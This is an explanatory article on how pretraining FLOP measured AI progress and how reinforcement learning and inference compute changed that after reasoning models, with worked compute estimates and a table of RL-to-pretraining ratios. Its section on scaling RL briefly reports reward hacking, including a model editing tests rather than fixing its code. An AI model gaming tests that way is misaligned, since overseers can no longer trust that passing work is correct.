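# Pretraining FLOP as a measure of AI progress after reasoning models

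## What is pretraining compute, and why was it used to measure AI progress?

Pretraining compute is the amount of computation used in the first stage of training a large language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Until 2024, pretraining FLOP was the usual headline measure of AI progress, because models with more of it tended to be better at almost everything and almost all of a model's training compute went into this stage. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Much of the ability of reasoning models comes from training after pretraining and from longer computation when the model is used, and pretraining FLOP does not include either of these.

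### The stages of a model's life

A language model is a mathematical function that reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

In pretraining, the developer starts from random parameters and runs trillions of tokens through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

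Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then stops changing the parameters and puts the model to use. Running a finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference, and the computation this takes is called inference compute, or test-time compute.

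The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such sequence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, extended the length of text it could take in at once to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, and finished with fine-tuning and RL.

### How to count FLOP

FLOP is a quantity of work, not a speed. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse.

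The standard estimate of a training run's compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from counting the operations needed for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming value and adding the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Together they take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens. The rule ignores some smaller computations, such as relating each token to earlier ones, which adds little unless the passages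 are very long.

For DeepSeek-V3 the rule needs one adjustment. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its designers divided much of it into specialised blocks, and only 37 billion parameters take part in processing any one token. N is this active number:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who used the full 671 billion would get an answer eighteen times too high.

A second way to estimate pretraining compute is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and by the speed of each chip. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, and dividing the estimate above by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is well below the chip's advertised peak, as it always is in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a job achieves is called its utilisation, and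 outsiders using this method have to guess it.

Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and a fivefold increase is about 0.7. Charts of training compute therefore use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis is a tenfold increase. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on such a chart, and extending the line shows where the trend would lead if it continued.

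### The scaling laws

What gave the FLOP count its standing was the discovery that it predicted something. Kaplan and colleagues trained a large set of language models, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. (Perplexity, another common figure, is the same quantity on a different scale.) Loss fell along a power law as compute rose:

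L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the upper end, though the researchers pointed out that it must flatten eventually. Details of design mattered far less than scale. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

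A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times the data. The next generation of models followed this advice. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned it. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss with a formula that keeps the two ingredients apart:

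L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training data. This fit and two other methods led to roughly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The group attributed part of the disagreement to how the earlier study reduced the size of the training adjustments. It had used the same timetable for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

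Chinchilla, a model built to test the new rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

That result also showed that pretraining FLOP works as a proxy for capability only among developers who use their compute about equally well, since Chinchilla is clearly better than Gopher with the same pretraining FLOP. The split between model size and training text that gives the lowest loss is also not always the best choice for a company. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, even if its loss is slightly worse than the same training budget could achieve.

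### Why forecasters liked it

The scaling laws did not predict how much a reduction in loss would improve a particular capability. For example, a model that predicts text 11% better is not 11% better at chemistry. In practice, however, models with lower loss repeatedly proved more useful across a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. It called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

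Compute also had a practical advantage over most alternatives because people outside a company could estimate it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for that training run, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10^23. OpenAI published neither the parameter count nor the token count for GPT-4, but Epoch AI still estimated its training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

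FLOP also stays the same as a unit over decades, and it has no maximum. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, stops being informative once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. Epoch AI lists an image-recognition network from 2010 at 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. GPT-4 took more than fifty billion times as much computation, and no single exam could sensibly be used to grade both systems. But each FLOP achieves more than it used to, because algorithms have improved. Epoch AI estimates this improvement at about threefold a year, with a range from two to six. Forecasters knew that algorithms were improving, and often treated this as a second trend to add to the growth in compute.

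Pretraining compute was also useful for extrapolation. Epoch AI tested this by starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and assuming that compute grew by a factor of four to five each year. This gives between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls in the middle of that range. The test is somewhat generous because the growth rate comes partly from the years being predicted. Data from before GPT-3 alone gives plausible growth factors of three to seven a year, and the resulting projections for GPT-4 differ by a factor of about ten. Even that error is tolerable for a quantity that had grown by many orders of magnitude. The researcher Ajeya Cotra based a well-known 2020 forecast of transformative AI on projected training compute, and lawmakers later wrote FLOP thresholds into AI regulation.

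### How fast it grew

The GPT series made the trend visible to people unfamiliar with scaling laws. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4, although by the estimates above GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. To continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, likened that to running an ordinary laptop for 30 million years. OpenAI did not continue the trend, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

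Growth across the industry has been steadier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase among the five largest models of each period is about 10,000-fold. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better ones and running them for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI calculates that beyond roughly nine months a developer would do better to wait for improved hardware and methods. If the trend continues, training runs will reach that limit around 2027.

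These figures cover a model's whole final training run, not pretraining alone. For most of the period the distinction hardly mattered.

### Two measures of capability

FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. Judging whether it still tracks the model's ability requires a measure of ability that covers many years of models, and two such measures are widely used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using models tested on several of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

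*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI runs. The tasks are mostly software work.

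### The assumption behind the measure

Using pretraining FLOP as a yardstick for AI took for granted that pretraining was nearly all of the compute that mattered. For years this was simply true. Until reasoning models arrived, by Epoch AI's account, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, was more lopsided still. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context and only 5,000 for post-training. (That last stage borrowed reasoning skills from a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, whose own training is not among the listed costs.)

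Inference compute also seemed safe to ignore. A finished model needs only the forward pass, so DeepSeek-V3 uses about 74 billion FLOP per token (2 × 37 billion active parameters). It would have to process about 44 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its pretraining did. A company with millions of customers may well reach that total, but this affects its electricity bill, not the quality of any one answer. Answers were short, and models gained little from writing longer ones, so pretraining accounted for almost all of the compute that shaped a model's score.

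## How do reinforcement learning and longer thinking make a model more capable?

The two uses of compute behind reasoning models, RL and inference, are closely connected. A trained model can do better on a hard problem by making several attempts or by writing a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before answering. Longer chains of thought help largely because the model was trained with RL.

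### Learning from scored attempts

RL needs a way to score each attempt. Mathematics and programming suit it well because software can compare a final number with the known answer or run the model's code against tests. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes as follows:

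1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same problem. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

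For attempt i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four attempts were correct, each correct one would get only 0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

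Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, even if the attempt includes a mistake that the model later corrected. The method relies on many attempts to compensate for this, since useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it is the kind it most needs to learn. The model also learns nothing when all four attempts succeed. RL of this kind therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, so the pretrained model must already be good enough to solve them occasionally.

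GRPO also limits how much one round of training can change the model. It caps the benefit of raising a token's probability past a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

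### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this kind of training in unusual detail. Its main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applied RL directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The researchers suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

In each of the run's 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 512 attempts per step. Fixed rules rewarded it for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek decided against using another neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

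The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The exam predates the July 2024 cut-off of the pretraining data, and DeepSeek's filter for copied test questions could miss paraphrases. But leaked answers are a poor explanation for the rise, because the model that scored 15.6% had the same pretraining. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off.

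The answers also became much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates from DeepSeek's charts that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 towards the end. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model increasingly went back over its own work. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

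R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added fine-tuning on readable examples and a second stage of RL that covered general requests. This greatly improved the model's writing and its ability to follow instructions, but its AIME score of 79.8% was barely above R1-Zero's.

### Agents and tools

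DeepSeek made little use of RL for software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. By 2026, developers were training models on such work at scale. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, took Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active), continued pretraining it, mostly on code, and then ran RL on realistic programming tasks.

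In each attempt at one of these tasks, the model reads and edits files, runs commands, and searches the code or the web, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Every attempt runs in its own virtual machine, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these in a single cluster. The reward depends on whether the finished code is correct, is concise, and follows good engineering practice.

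Cursor still compared attempts within a group but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division can exaggerate small differences in reward. If four attempts all succeed and differ only in a small style score, their rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The original formula gives the last attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed. Without the division, its advantage is −0.0075.

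Two other changes deal with length. When a task outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the model writes a summary and continues from there. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so the model learns what to keep in them. Cursor also subtracts a length penalty from the reward, which rises steeply for the first steps and then flattens. An unnecessary step therefore lowers the reward more on an easy task than on one that takes hundreds of steps. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, though part of that gain comes from the extra pretraining.

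Patel and AJ (2025) explain in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that when a program can't check the answer to a task, developers use another model to grade each attempt against written criteria. They also explain that long tasks are harder to learn from because an attempt with ten times as many steps may still end in a single reward, which gives the model much less information per step. Reward hacking can occur even when tests determine the reward. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code.

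### Longer chains and more attempts

Developers can also improve results by using more inference compute on each task, without changing the model. This is called inference scaling, and it takes two forms.

The simplest way to give a model more computation on a question is to let it write a longer chain of thought. A model uses about 2N FLOP for each token it writes, where N is its number of active parameters, regardless of the question's difficulty. If it has to answer immediately, it can do very little computation first. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more and refer back to earlier results. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, a 100-token answer takes about 7 × 10^12 FLOP, and an 8,000-token answer takes 80 times as much. Reasoning models adjust the length to the problem to some extent, but DeepSeek found that R1 still wrote too much on simple questions.

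The alternative is to make many attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99% chance in 44. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

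The formula applies to individual problems, and using it on a benchmark's average accuracy overestimates pass@k. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is 10%, for which the formula gives a pass@10 of 65%. The actual pass@10 is 45%, and pass@k cannot exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes.

A correct attempt is also of little use unless there is a way to identify it. For code, tests can often do this. For a question with a short answer, the usual method is to choose the answer that appears most often across attempts. This voting helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, but it does harm when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it answers correctly.

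OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, shows how much the method of choosing among attempts matters. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote among 64 raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and it slightly lowered the score on the biology questions.

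Programming showed the same dependence. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many more than 50 programs for each problem, and a selection procedure chose which to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. In that case the contest's grader identified the best programs, and most real tasks have no such grader.

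### The o1 charts

The same post included two charts that became the best-known illustration of the change in how models improve. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem. The left chart plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the right chart plots it against the compute the model used for thinking during the test. In both, accuracy rises fairly steadily as compute increases on a logarithmic scale.

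Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor. As with the scaling laws for pretraining, returns diminish but don't stop suddenly. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. It gave no FLOP figures for either axis. Neither chart shows pretraining compute, so every dot would have the same value if only pretraining were counted.

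A developer spends compute on RL once, and every later answer benefits. Longer thinking requires whoever runs the model to use more compute on each question.

### The FLOP cost of an RL run

The arithmetic for pretraining needs only a small extension to cover RL. Each token costs about 2N FLOP to write and then the usual 6N to train on. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, the total for T tokens is

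C ≈ 2NT + 6NT = 8NT

For 10^11 tokens and a model with 37 billion active parameters, this gives

8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that pretraining took for DeepSeek-V3, which has this number of active parameters.

The figure of 8N is approximate. Comparing the model with a reference copy, as DeepSeek did, takes another forward pass, and reusing the same attempts for a second update adds 6N per token. Discarding attempts before training saves 6N per discarded token. Long answers also take more compute per token, because the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that at an average length of 4,000 tokens, this roughly doubles the compute needed to write answers for a model with DeepSeek-V3's design.

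The count of a model's FLOP leaves out some of the computation involved. The virtual machines in which agents work mostly run on ordinary processors, as Patel and AJ note, so their computation is not included. When another model grades the attempts, its computation must be counted separately.

### Why RL takes more chip time than its FLOP suggest

RL gets much less computation out of each hour of chip time than pretraining, mainly because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can load the parameters from memory once and use them on thousands of tokens together. When the model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to load all the active parameters again for each new token.

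*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's A100 chip. The chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and it can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate about 14 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens uses only 0.6% of the chip's peak speed because most of the time goes to reading from memory. Generating many answers at once helps because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but memory is still the bottleneck in this example even with 64 answers at a time.

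Large differences in answer length make this worse. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) measured a set of mathematics problems on which 99% of answers were shorter than about 20,000 tokens but the longest ran to 28,000. In the standard arrangement, no chip can start training until the last answer is complete. Until then, some chips sit idle and others work on only a few answers each. Across four combinations of task and hardware, the standard arrangement achieved 57% to 83% of the maximum throughput the researchers calculated was possible.

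The last answers to finish can take up much of the writing time. In tests for *BatchGen* (2026), the final handful of very long answers accounted for 30% to 80% of it. In one test for *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), computation per chip fell from 13.7 trillion operations a second to 0.11 trillion as the last answers finished.

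Many developers now use separate chips to write answers and train the model at the same time, as Cursor did for Composer 2. The training chips no longer have to wait for the slowest answer, but some answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable. *TAILROLL* (2026) found that the chips writing the answers still spent as much time idle as before.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts in total. At Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 2.1 × 10^10 tokens, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the 8N rule. DeepSeek reports that the run took 101,000 chip-hours on the same type of chip it used for pretraining.

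| | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 6 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| Chip-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| FLOP per second per chip | 340 trillion | about 17 trillion | 5% |

By this estimate, RL took about 20 times as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining. The average answer length is the weakest part of the calculation, but if answers were twice as long, RL would still take 10 times as much. Epoch AI had considered such low efficiency unrealistic. It also estimated that the run used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundred times the figure above, mainly because DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many attempts it used at each step. Epoch AI used numbers from *DeepSeekMath* instead, which turned out to be 128 times too high.

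### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so it is unclear whether RL gives the model new abilities or only makes it use those from pretraining more reliably. Pretraining FLOP matters more if RL only improves reliability, because pretraining then sets the limit on what a reasoning model can do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The RL versions were clearly better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On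 one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version.

For example, a model might solve problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. If RL raises the rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the original model would solve 96% of such problems on average, and the RL version only 50%.

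A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number despite faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the RL version had one for 23 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the RL versions' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

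*DeepSeek-R1* is partly consistent with this view. It concludes that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and notes that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code for RL to build on.

Later experiments suggest that the limit depends on how developers carry out RL. Cai and colleagues first reproduced the original result on five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL left the share of problems solved within 256 attempts almost unchanged, at half a percentage point below the starting models. They then found problems at the edge of each model's ability and fine-tuned the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model before applying RL. After three rounds, the share was 9.8 points above the starting models. This shows that a model can go beyond its original range with very little outside help, but not that RL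 alone can achieve this, because the new ideas may have come from the stronger model's solutions.

Cursor's results are a more direct challenge. During the RL stage of Composer 2, both the average score and the best score among several attempts kept rising, and Cursor concluded that RL was widening the range of problems the model could solve. The model was far larger than any that Yue and colleagues tested, and it learned by working with tools over many steps, one of the changes they had suggested might overcome the limit. Still, a rise in the best of several attempts is weaker evidence than a comparison with the original model over hundreds of attempts, where Yue and colleagues found the reversal.

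The distinction can matter less to a user than it seems. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, it is useful only to someone who can pay for all 256 and recognise the correct one. After RL, the model may solve the problem on the first try.

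## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning compared with pretraining?

In the first reasoning models, RL used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did. In July 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, reported that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A 2026 model from Cursor used several times as much compute after pretraining as during it. Most leading developers publish no figures, so the evidence consists of a handful of disclosures and a larger number of estimates.

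In the table below, "disclosed" figures come from the developer, "inferred" figures follow by arithmetic from disclosed numbers, and "estimated" figures are outsiders' calculations from partial evidence.

| Date | Model | Compute relative to pretraining | What the figure counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to early 2025 | OpenAI's o-series | 1% to 30% | RL, in FLOP | Estimated |
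| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | All post-training, in chip-hours | Inferred |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% of chip-hours, 0.2% of FLOP | RL | Chip-hours inferred, FLOP estimated |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | All post-training | Estimated |
| April 2025 | o3 | No ratio, but ten times the RL of o1 | RL, unit not given | Disclosed |
| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 0.4% | RL, in FLOP | Estimated |
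| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | RL, in FLOP | Estimated |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 100% | RL, unit not given | Disclosed |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10% to 200% | RL | Estimated |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | All post-training, as a cost | Disclosed |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen models | About 5% | All post-training | Estimated |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | All post-training, unit not given | Disclosed |
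| 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% | All training added by Cursor, unit not given | Inferred |

RL looks larger relative to pretraining when measured in chip-hours or dollars than in FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, an RL run that takes as much chip time as pretraining performs half as many FLOP.

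### The first reasoning models

OpenAI has disclosed one comparison between its own models, a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute that it showed when it presented o3. The chart puts the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Epoch AI concludes that the compute axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scores around 25% with about 10,000 times less compute than o3, and a model with so little total training would be very unlikely to score that high.

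The chart gives no amounts. Epoch AI made a rough estimate for o1 based on DeepSeek-R1, which had similar scores. It estimated that R1's RL took about 20% of the pretraining compute. DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest that the R1 estimate was about a hundred times too high, so it is a poor guide to o1. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1% to 30% for RL compute as a share of the pretraining compute of the underlying models, which it presumed to be GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

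In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours would have cost about $200,000 at a typical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which is within that range.

Two other developers published enough detail for Epoch AI to estimate their RL compute. Nvidia reported 140,000 chip-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At 30% utilisation, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model it was derived from. Nvidia's true figure may be much lower, since R1-Zero seems to have run at under 2% utilisation. In each of 90 training steps, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning made eight attempts at each of 64 problems. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generated some 460 million tokens, which took roughly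 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

Both models scored well with so little RL partly because they were first fine-tuned on other models' reasoning. Nvidia used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither figure includes the compute used to create R1 or o3-mini. A high score is therefore not enough to tell how much RL a developer ran.

### Grok 4

The first claim that RL compute matched pretraining compute came with Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its 200,000-chip cluster, with more than ten times the compute used previously. A chart at the launch event, which had no numbers or units, showed an RL bar about as tall as the pretraining bar and the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

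xAI made several other statements about scale, and they are easy to misread. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, an article for The Information, the company said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reports a broader claim from Elon Musk, the head of xAI, that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4.

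The second step cannot refer to total training compute if the chart is right. Call the pretraining compute of each model P. Grok 4's RL then also took P, and Grok 3's took 0.1P:

Grok 4 total / Grok 3 total = (P + P) / (P + 0.1P) ≈ 1.8

The tenfold increase was in RL alone, so total training compute less than doubled. But another tenfold increase in RL, with the same pretraining, would multiply the total by 5.5, from 2P to 11P.

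It is also unclear whether equal bars mean equal FLOP or equal chip time. If they mean chip time, Epoch AI's utilisation ranges imply that RL used between one-seventh and four-thirds as many FLOP as pretraining. xAI said it had made its training six times as compute-efficient, but did not explain how it measured this.

The claim is at least physically plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours in total and cost $490 million, though it based these figures largely on the same vague statements. Half of those chip-hours, spread over 200,000 chips, would take about 26 days.

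### When later training exceeds pretraining

At DeepSeek, post-training grew at least fiftyfold relative to pretraining in a year. Post-training for DeepSeek-V3 took 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek argued that other open models did poorly on hard tasks partly because their developers had invested too little in post-training.

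The money paid for more than one RL run. DeepSeek first used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. It then used their answers as training data for the final model and ran RL on that model too. For tasks involving tools, it built more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts.

Other large developers seem to have moved more slowly. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that post-training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They believed that Google had raised the amount for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with its rivals. They did not show how they reached these figures. If the figures are roughly right, a developer could stay near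 the front in 2025 while using little compute for RL relative to pretraining.

Cursor's models have the highest ratios on record. The company built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but used 20 times as much RL. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor said that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The remaining 15% went into pretraining Kimi K2.5, the open model it is built on, so the later training took about 5.7 times as much compute as pretraining (85/15).

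RL accounts for an unknown part of the 85%, because the figure also includes Cursor's continued pretraining of the model, which a strict definition would count as pretraining. Cursor's position is also unusual. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had already pretrained Kimi K2.5 and released it openly, so Cursor could use all its compute for further training. A company that pretrains its own models has to divide its compute between pretraining and later training. Cursor will soon face that choice, because it is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

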